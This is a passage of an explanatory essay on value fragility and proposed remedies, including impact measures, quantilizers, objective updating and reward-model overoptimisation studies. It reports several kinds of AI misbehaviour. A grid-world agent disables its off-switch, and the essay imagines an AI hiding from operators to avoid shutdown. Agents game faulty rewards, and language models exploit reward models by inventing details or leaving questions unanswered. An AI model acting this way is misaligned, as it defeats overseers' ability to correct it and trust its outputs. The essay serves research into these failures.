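Anyone would call the AI low-impact only if its last output is the light, but the idea of impact alone doesn't support this answer. A utility function could give 100 points if no yellow light shines in the room during the next hour, and subtract an astronomically large number if one does. By that standard, the war would have a low impact compared with the catastrophe of the light. Armstrong calls this a very stupid utility function, but calling it stupid relies on human values. His less artificial example is a benevolent utility function that heavily discounts the future. Under that function,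 any delay in improving the world is intolerable, so even an AI that sits still does enormous harm.

Physics doesn't supply a standard either. Every action is irreversible because entropy always increases, and the action's effects spread at the speed of light. Researchers like to test whether a robot can do its job without breaking a vase, but a robot that steers round the vase still changes the air currents in the room for ever. Somebody has to decide that vases matter and air currents don't, and how much change to something important counts as small.

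Those decisions require much less than a full account of human values. Nearly everyone would agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about air currents. Armstrong concludes that defining low impact is strictly easier than giving an AI the right values, since one definition would suit people with very different moral views.

This exception is compatible with value fragility because a low-impact AI uses its list of simplified values to check that a plan leaves the world much as it was, rather than as a goal to maximise. Friendship, novelty and whatever else the list omits should therefore mostly stay as they are. An omission can still do damage. A household robot whose list covered breakages and injuries but not privacy might publish the family's letters, though that would be a much smaller loss than a universe without privacy.

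One commenter on the post thought Armstrong was asking for too much certainty. The yellow-light example resembles a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method succeeds in every conceivable case. Programming language researchers face such theorems all the time and still get decent results in most cases. An AI with natural concepts probably wouldn't treat hatred of yellow lights as a reasonable goal. The commenter therefore thought designers could reason informally and be justifiably confident of a good outcome, though not confident enough to put the risk below one in a billion.

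Armstrong replied that if some utility functions are unreasonable, somebody has to define "reasonable", at least in part. His many failures in this area had convinced him that defining it was much harder than the rest of the problem. Armstrong and the person he was answering both expect the AI to need some sense of what people care about, but they disagree about whether designers must specify it or can rely on the AI to learn it.

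### Keeping other goals within reach

Another commenter thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. They argued that an impact measure should track how well the AI *could* score on various utility functions if it tried, rather than how the world currently scores on them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) turned this idea into a method called *attainable utility preservation*.

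Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and wrecking a machine interferes with making anything the machine could have produced. The designers' real goal is probably among those affected, even if they stated it badly. So a robot that preserves its ability to pursue a wide range of goals will probably still be able to pursue the right one once its designers correct their mistake.

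The designers give the agent a main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(a) be the best score the agent could expect on that goal after taking action a. The agent then maximises

R(a) − λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(nothing)),

where "nothing" means not acting at this step and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot could score 10 on each of three auxiliary goals if it did nothing. A shortcut earns a main reward of 1 but breaks a machine, which leaves the attainable scores at 10, 4 and 2, a total change of 14 out of 30. With the penalty weight λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. A slower route earns 0.9 and lowers one attainable score by 1, so it is worth 0.88. The robot takes the slower route, although nobody specified that machines matter.

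The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that expects its operators to switch it off could achieve far more on almost any goal by hiding from them. If the formula penalised only losses, it would not penalise hiding.

Turner and his co-authors tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an ordinary learning agent might push a crate irretrievably into a corner or bump into a person on the way to its goal. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent careful. If the ability to achieve one goal had little to do with the ability to achieve another, they would have needed an enormous number of goals before one resembled "don't have side effects".

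The simplest version of the agent did disable its off-switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step. Since it could still disable the switch after waiting, the difference looked small. Turner and his co-authors suggest comparing the consequences several steps ahead. They also found that an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because reaching the goal square would end the episode and leave it unable to do anything else. The commenter who doubted the yellow-light argument similarly complained that impact measures in general either fail to prevent catastrophes or stop the AI from doing anything useful.

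*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later found that an agent could complete its task and avoid many side effects by preserving its ability to achieve just one random auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents, because the original requires the agent to calculate its best attainable scores, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

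Attainable utility answers part of Armstrong's objection. A nuclear war would severely reduce a robot's ability to achieve nearly any goal, while a yellow light would affect very few goals, so a measure based on random goals will usually rank the two correctly. But what the random goals are about depends on what the model describes. In the grid worlds, they concern the positions of things like crates and vases, because those worlds contain no air currents. In a model that tracked every molecule in a room, most random goals would concern the air. The choice of what to describe therefore reflects the designer's values, which Armstrong had warned can be hidden in a model's assumptions.

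It is also hard to design an impact measure that separates unwanted side effects from the purpose of the task. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a robot that builds a house for someone. Living there could change the occupant's career and the local economy, and a measure that compares the world with what would have happened otherwise counts these changes as impact. The robot could reduce its measured impact by building the house and keeping the occupant out. The problem is worse for a task such as curing cancer, where people want large effects.

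### Fixing the other attributes, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's overoptimisation theorems apply to a robot that pursues one incomplete objective for ever and is free to sacrifice anything the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine what happens when either condition changes.

An incomplete objective is safe if the robot must keep every attribute the objective leaves out exactly at its current level, and the objective scores the remaining attributes as the designers would, given those levels. Since the omitted attributes don't change, any rise in the robot's score is an equal rise in true utility.

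Their recommender system shows how this safety can limit improvement. The system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 17.6. If it optimises for revenue and engagement and must leave the other two unchanged, it cannot raise the total, because 2 and 2 is already the best division of the resources it may use. If it optimises for revenue and diversity instead, it brings both to 5 and raises the total to 18.8.

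The other remedy is to let the robot change everything while a person updates its objective often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility a person gains from it per unit of resources. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.25, more than three times that of diversity and well-being. They prove that if the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the robot wastes nothing, any sufficiently small change that raises the robot's score also raises true utility.

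Revenue and engagement were therefore a good choice at first. The designers' mistake was to leave the objective in place after all four attributes had reached 5. If they had checked regularly, they could have switched the system off at that point.

The guarantee no longer holds once the attributes in the objective are no more sensitive than the next one on the list, which can happen before the world reaches its best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the remedies gets the world to that state. In each round, the objective contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. The recommender might first bring revenue and diversity to 5, then do the same for engagement and well-being. It reaches the maximum of 20, although its objective never contained more than two of the four attributes its designers cared about at a time.

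This is a striking result for anyone who thinks that only a complete objective can be safe, but it rests on strong assumptions:

- **The robot is efficient.** It lowers an unmentioned attribute only when that frees resources for one it counts. Without this assumption, a robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a trace of revenue, and the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately.
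- **The world changes slowly** compared with the time people take to react, because the guarantee covers only small changes.
- **People can still intervene.** The robot mustn't stop them from changing its objective or switching it off.

People must also know what they currently care about most. That is easier than listing everything they value, since a hungry person can ask for food without a theory of the good life. But they could overlook an attribute that is running out. Holding attributes fixed poses a similar difficulty, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because the robot must avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. It would have to know to keep the vases fixed but not the air currents.

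The lower bound on information that Marklund and colleagues proved in 2026 applies to an objective that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. They expect continual updating to reduce the burden. People could give feedback on what they see the agent do, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up evidence about people's wishes from its surroundings. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

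### Choosing something good instead of the best

An AI could also search less hard. Taylor and colleagues use the term *mild optimisation* for the problem of designing a system that achieves its goal fairly well and then stops trying.

The obvious design is a *satisficer*, which accepts the first plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues point out that a good-enough plan can still be extreme. If a clever system is asked to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would easily meet the requirement.

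Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, illustrates the danger of maximising with an AI that maximises its stock-market winnings even if this causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those human traders take. It ranks them by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among those at random, in proportion to how common they were originally.

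*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that quantilization is safer because it never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as random selection from the original collection would. If the hidden effects of actions can only be harmful, and a randomly selected action does an average harm of k, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most k/q.

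Suppose there are 10,000 equally common trading plans. One of them causes a crash that does 1,000 units of harm, and the others do none. Assume the worst case, in which the harmful plan also makes the most money.

| The AI chooses from | Average percentile by profit | Chance of the crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| The top 10% | 95 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
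| The top 1% | 99.5 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| The best plan only | 100 | Certain | 1,000 |

The limit holds for any kind of harm, so the designers don't have to know which values their objective omits, only that ordinary plans do little harm on average. But the limit applies to each choice separately, so an AI that chose from the top 1% a hundred times would have a 63% chance of causing at least one crash.

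Moderate selection can also beat both random choice and maximisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a faulty reward scores it highest, at 0.64 against 0.62 and 0.48 for the other two. A random output has an average acceptability of 0.74, and a maximiser always gets 0.4. A quantilizer that chose from the top half, as ranked by the reward, would average 0.88, because it would nearly always pick the best output. If it chose from only the top 2%, it would do as badly as the maximiser.

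Marklund and colleagues call their similar result about weak optimisers "Goldilocks' Law". Their agent maximises its objective minus a penalty for departing from a harmless starting policy, and the difficulty is finding the right size for the penalty. *MONA* (2025), a paper on limiting how far ahead an agent optimises, objects in a table of alternatives that distance from a safe policy is unrelated to risk and that "good enough" is hard to assess for a quantilizer.

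Carey also found that the guarantee requires a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed the score the objective gives it. Without this limit, large hidden benefits and harms could cancel out across ordinary actions, making them look safe on average, and the quantilizer might then select mainly the harmful ones. An autonomous agent whose actions have far-reaching consequences may well face this problem.

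In Carey's experiments, agents learned three simulated tasks from faulty rewards. In the hopping task, the reward was for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and scored points. Quantilizers did better than maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of human players only at hopping, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that quantilizers avoid the maximiser's failures than that they outperform the people they imitate.

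Quantilizers also become much less useful as tasks get harder. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, an AI that chooses from the top 1% will almost never find it. To find it reliably, the AI would have to choose from about the top billionth, and its expected harm could then be up to a billion times that of an ordinary plan. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem, because designers need a set of actions that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% will still solve the task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that satisficers and quantilizers would restrict all of an agent's planning, significantly reduce its performance, and be unlikely to be cost-effective. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to an advocate of risk-averse AI in a discussion in Forethought's newsletter.

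### When the world becomes unfamiliar

All these proposals leave the objective wrong and limit what an AI does with it. A quantilizer limits how strongly the AI optimises, while an impact penalty limits how much of the world it may change. Frequent updating limits how long any one mistake can do damage. MONA similarly has the agent optimise over a short horizon, while an overseer judges whether each step looks promising for the longer term. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this prevented language-model agents from gaming their rewards through multi-step plans. Value fragility is a claim about strong optimisation, so it applies less when any of these limits is in place.

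Armstrong agrees that such limits can work for a time. His research agenda describes an AI tool that people keep contained. They choose its questions and judge its answers, so their judgement supplies the values it lacks. He worries that more powerful AIs will put people in situations that nobody has faced before, where their judgement is less reliable and they are easier to manipulate. People may not notice this transition as it happens, he adds.

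The worry applies to each kind of limit. A quantilizer needs a record of ordinary actions that turned out to be harmless, and there is no such record for running an economy of digital minds. The agreement about vases and air currents also comes from familiar life, and people of different moral views might not agree on whether copying a mind and deleting the copy is a small change. People also can't correct an objective in time if they don't recognise what they are losing.

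Armstrong also doubts that people can keep a simple method safe by patching each fault they notice. When they can't think of any more faults, there may still be some they can't predict, and an AI couldn't learn how to handle those from a list of patches. He would use the complete synthesis to explain each patch. For example, lies about preferences mislead because the speaker's words don't match their mental models. An AI given that explanation could look for the same mismatch in situations its designers never considered.

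His argument is weaker against an AI that leaves the world familiar. A warehouse robot with a good impact penalty raises no new moral questions, and it would be odd to delay using it until we have a complete theory of its owner's values. But people want powerful AI largely to do things they can't do themselves, and Marklund and colleagues note that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. Developers therefore have a reason to relax the limits as their systems improve. Even if they don't, a million AIs that each change the world a little could together make it unfamiliar.

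## What language models show about learning many values

Armstrong's procedure, published in 2019, has an AI collect a person's preferences piece by piece and then weigh them against each other. Since then, language models have learned a great deal about what people value by predicting huge amounts of text, without anyone listing those values. A designer can now write a short instruction and rely on the model to fill in the rest. If that works, a simple objective need not leave out parts of human values, and one step in the case for complete synthesis fails.

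### Faces and nostrils

The researcher Katja Grace made an early version of this point in 2019. She noticed that in the usual examples of fragile value, somebody writes down what makes a future good and forgets boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces rarely makes this kind of mistake. What it learns about faces may be slightly off, but it usually includes all the important parts. Grace guessed that values learned from examples would also be slightly off, but would be much less likely than a written list to destroy everything of worth.

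Critics replied that an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring option, not a typical one. Someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that best meets their standard of quality, not the most likely one. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they can end up with noise and meaningless patterns, even if the network recognises ordinary photographs well. A learned value function could likewise be accurate about nearly everything and still contain something like the thin spike that Cross and colleagues constructed. One reader answered that Grace had claimed only that learned models don't leave out anything important, which the record of machine learning supports. So learning from examples seems a good defence against leaving out a value, but a much weaker one against overrating some strange outcome.

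John Wentworth and Rohin Shah argued about whether a learned concept would match the human one. Wentworth pointed out that a network may treat two outcomes as similar when a person would see them as very different. Shah thought machine learning was good at learning which things are alike, and predicted that vision systems with richer data would end up with roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values. He also thought that a match nobody can check is useless for safety, and compared relying on one to trusting the record of smaller bridges when building the world's largest. Shah was predicting what would happen and wasn't claiming that designers could guarantee it. He agreed that freezing an AI's learned values and then making it far more capable could well go badly, but he expected the AI to keep learning.

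Human behaviour also provides too few examples to settle some questions. A commenter asked what an AI that learned from human behaviour would conclude about creating happy people who would otherwise never exist. People disagree about this, and everyday life hardly tests their views, so the designer would have to tell the AI how to decide.

### Asking a model what is good

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) applied similar reasoning to language models. Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never doubted that a very capable AI would understand human values, and always expected that making it care about those values would be hard. But he argues that they also saw a serious difficulty between the two, which he calls value identification. Designers need a function that rates how good any outcome is.

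In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. Nate Soares took a similar example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett didn't expect AI systems of the near future to make mistakes like these. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant. He concluded that a designer would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function, meaning one about as good as human judgement.

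This would make part of Armstrong's work much easier. His AI has to predict how a person would answer thousands of short hypothetical questions, and a language model can generate guesses in minutes. But Barnett's standard is the judgement of an average human, whereas Armstrong wants to preserve a particular person's preferences, including the unusual ones.

Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people will approve of had never seemed hard to him. He thinks the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, which he distinguishes sharply from getting it into the AI's picture of the world. He expects the complexity of values to cause trouble here, because if designers have only an unreliable method for shaping those preferences, they are less likely to succeed with a complex target than with a simple one.

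A commenter suggested that the target might now have a short description, because a program can contain the instruction to ask GPT what is good. Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves the alignment problem. Defenders of Barnett thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the details of its decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and have access to all its information. That is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that the AI will act on the answer.

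Others questioned how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who mostly sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences. He thought the problem was getting powerful AIs to care *robustly*, so that their concern generalises correctly, isn't mixed with other aims, and survives much stronger optimisation. He would have changed his mind if, for example, there had been a model that users couldn't trick into ignoring its rules, even without a separate filter on its inputs and outputs.

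Kovarik's version of the objection applies whatever it means for a machine to want something. It also covers an AI that does care, but about slightly wrong things, like Carlsmith's assistant with its faulty idea of honesty. Good answers in ordinary conversation are much better evidence about such conversations than about what happens when a powerful system searches for the outcome that scores highest by those answers.

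### One principle or many

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether a language model could learn to behave well from one short principle. They used constitutional AI, a method in which training feedback comes from an AI that follows a written list of principles, instead of from people. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, they replaced the list with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in motives such as gaining power, although the principle doesn't mention power. More detailed lists of principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

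The instruction "do what's best for humanity" relies on what a language model has already learned about people. This makes it different from "maximise happiness" written as a formula, although it looks like an extreme simplified value model by the definition used so far. The components are still in the model, so the designer no longer has to list them, but the designer also loses a way of inspecting them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI constitutions with legal ones, notes that the model with the general principle detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback. It warns that a vague principle may reduce transparency, because nobody can predict how the model will apply it.

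*C3AI* (2025) later tested smaller models, comparing one trained on principles drawn from a set of 58 with one trained on 15 that a statistical procedure had selected from the same set. The shorter list did no visible harm to general ability. Both models and the one they started from scored between 0.658 and 0.663 on a standard test of knowledge, though that test did not measure which values survived. The models were better at following specific prohibitions, such as avoiding harmful content, than broad positive aims, such as benefiting humanity. This is compatible with the Anthropic result, because Kundu and colleagues reported success only for their largest models, and a small model has less knowledge with which to interpret a broad aim.

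Companies still use written principles to shape their models. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its mainline, general-access Claude models. The company hopes that people who build powerful AI can help that AI "embody the best in humanity". On its own, that phrase is about as broad as the principle in the 2023 experiment, and a model can act on it only by drawing on what it has already learned about people.

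### Many judgements, one number

A language model's knowledge of human values doesn't by itself determine which answers its training rewards. In the standard method, developers train a separate *reward model* to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model reduces many human judgements to one number.

It usually learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. If the reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will pick the first with probability

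1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores predict an even split between two answers, and a lead of 1 predicts that about 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

Suppose six people in ten prefer a brief answer to some question, and four in ten prefer a detailed one. The reward model then scores the brief answer about 0.4 higher. The score doesn't record that the minority wanted an explanation, or that some of the majority were in a hurry. A language model that always gave the higher-scoring answer would never give the detailed one. The minority's preference affects the score but not the outcome, like the bacon eater's weakened wish for bacon.

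Developers soften this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the movement by the *KL divergence*, which is zero if the model still gives each answer with the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the best policy under such a penalty. It follows the exponential formula that Cross and colleagues used to illustrate optimising power, where a weaker penalty means a larger k. If the brief and detailed answers started equally likely, the model gives the brief one 60% of the time at k = 1 and 98% at k = 10.

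*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. According to the review, this can reduce complex, culturally situated ideas to binary choices.

The reasons behind a judgement matter even when the reward is a single number. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories, with a much stronger model standing in for the human expert. The expert wrote a detailed assessment of each story before giving it a mark out of 100. When the small model trained on marks from a weak grader that hadn't learned from the expert, it achieved only 8% of the improvement that the expert's own marks could produce. With a grader that learned from the expert's full assessments, and received fresh ones as training went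 on, it achieved about 80%, using up to twenty times fewer expert assessments than training directly on the expert's marks. A grader given only the marks was much easier to exploit, and its agreement with the expert fell rapidly. This supports Armstrong's preference for looking at the judgements behind people's choices, although his method also ends by adding everything up.

### What happens as the score rises

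In the classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises a learned reward too hard. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each of these proxies, and checked the results against the gold model.

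The simplest way to optimise was to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where α reflects how much good the proxy does at first and β how quickly its errors take over. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by rewarding good answers, gave a slightly different curve that also rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more data both raised the peak.

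The fall matters for value fragility because independent errors that follow a bell curve would have slowed the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues inferred that there must be another cause, such as errors that become larger or more systematic in unusual answers.

Adding more data improves results surprisingly slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken literally, doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would require about 130 billion. This formula explained 99.2% of the variation for their smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Their theory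 also assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, which is pessimistic about values in the same way as the theorem of Marklund and colleagues.

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always make things worse eventually. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score, which makes every number wrong but still ranks the answers correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the things that optimisation pushes towards.

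In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) examined those errors directly. They trained two small language models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, against reward models from each family. The reward models predicted held-out preferences equally well, with about 80% accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in the proxy's score was not matched by a rise in the gold score, yet the gold score levelled off and hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training penalty for moving away from the original model. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell further.

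Results on more unusual questions looked much worse. Neither reward model could check facts. Qwen's gave higher scores to answers with confident details, and Llama's to answers that seemed diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models ordinary factual questions and questions about some 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist.

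| Language model | Reward model | Correct answers | Left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Two equally accurate reward models, neither of which measured truth, thus produced nearly opposite faults. A designer who knew only that truth was missing couldn't have predicted which fault would appear, because that depended on what the proxy rewarded instead. The designer would also have seen little sign of the faults in the ordinary test questions, since few had false premises or lacked an answer.

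The closest thing to a test of omission fragility comes from training with *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each question. A rubric for a medical question might give points for naming a likely cause and advising the patient to see a doctor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such rubrics in medicine and science. The rubrics contained about 26 criteria each in a sample of 500 questions. Three leading models from different companies then compared the trained medical model with the original.

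Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but when they judged the answers as a whole, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about a point, even though a strong model had applied the rubrics during training. When a weak model applied them, overall quality fell by more than twice as much.

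Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the contents of the lists caused the decline. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or long-winded. The evidence is correlational, and the judges were other AI models, so it doesn't prove that the missing criteria caused the decline. But it fits the fragility argument, in which an optimiser sacrifices unlisted goods to get more of the listed ones.

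This result is awkward for Armstrong's remedy, though, because a list of 26 criteria missed losses that judges noticed when they simply asked which answer was better. Replacing the rubrics with the judges' overall verdict in training would make that verdict the new proxy, and the model would start to exploit its weaknesses too.

Longer training can turn such losses into an outright decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical training run in which the score on a separate health benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In science, the score on a separate benchmark fell 22 points from its peak.

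These results show that learned objectives go wrong under optimisation in the way Goodhart's law predicts, but they don't show that the outcome is ruinous. The models could only write answers, and most of the runs either stayed fairly close to the starting model or stopped after a few hundred steps. The medical answers became too long and slightly less accurate, but they were still medical answers. Experiments at this scale can't settle the fragility argument's original question, which is whether a far more powerful system would lose a little of what people value or nearly all of it.

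Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy's score with the gold score on a random sample of answers and penalised the model when the proxy's score had been much higher. With the expected penalty held constant, frequent checks with mild penalties worked better than rare checks with severe ones. Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so they checked often and stopped training when the expert's marks began to fall. Both findings are some evidence for correcting an objective early rather than trying to perfect it in advance.

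### Values that nobody maximises

All of these experiments train a system to maximise a score. Alex Turner, who helped develop attainable utility preservation, thinks this is why the problem looks so hard. If an AI searches every possible plan for the one with the highest score, the score has to be accurate for all of them. Turner doubts that anyone will ever produce such a score, but he argues that having values doesn't require one.

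He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would *judge* to be hard work. A sufficiently clever boy would then look for ways to fool her, and her judgement would have to withstand every trick he could think of. She could instead make him care about working hard itself. He would then have no reason to look for tricks, because fooling his mother, or himself, wouldn't get any work done.

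On Turner's account, a value is a collection of influences on a person's decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who values sweets might have thousands of these. One makes them reach for a sweet they can see, and another makes their mouth water at the word. Removing the second, or making some of the others slightly stronger or weaker, wouldn't stop them from valuing sweets. Similarly, if two pupils care about school, but one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning, both will probably do well. People use values like these to guide their search for plans, not to find the plan that scores highest on them, so the values needn't produce sensible scores for every possible plan.

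Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking will try to avoid plans that exploit its mistakes. An AI that wants diamonds can predict that being tricked into seeing diamonds everywhere would leave it with fewer real diamonds, so it won't look for ways to be tricked. He accepts that the AI could still make errors, but sees no reason for it to seek out the worst ones.

If this is right, it undermines Armstrong's plan more than his premise. Turner thinks that much of the need for accuracy comes from maximising a single utility function, and that a person's values already work without such a function. Armstrong could reply with his stability argument that such loose collections of preferences won't last once people can modify their own minds.

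Another critic thought Turner had drawn the wrong distinction. A score can also consist of a billion small patterns, each with its own grade, and losing a few would matter just as little. On this view, safety comes from having many overlapping parts, which also protects a synthesis of thousands of preferences. The critic thought Turner was really arguing against simple scores that nobody updates and that are subjected to an enormous search.

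Turner's argument is also about damage within a value. Someone who loses one of the thousand influences behind their love of sweets still loves sweets, but an AI that never acquired any concern for consciousness has nothing to steer it towards conscious life. Turner agrees that a superintelligent AI that cared mainly about something irrelevant, and not at all about people, would be fatal if it optimised the whole future. On his account, getting each value exactly right matters less, but designers would still have to make sure that the vital ones are present. He proposes a way training might instil a single value, such as a desire for diamonds, but says that the proposal has real open questions and that his sketch of how such an agent would plan leaves a lot out.
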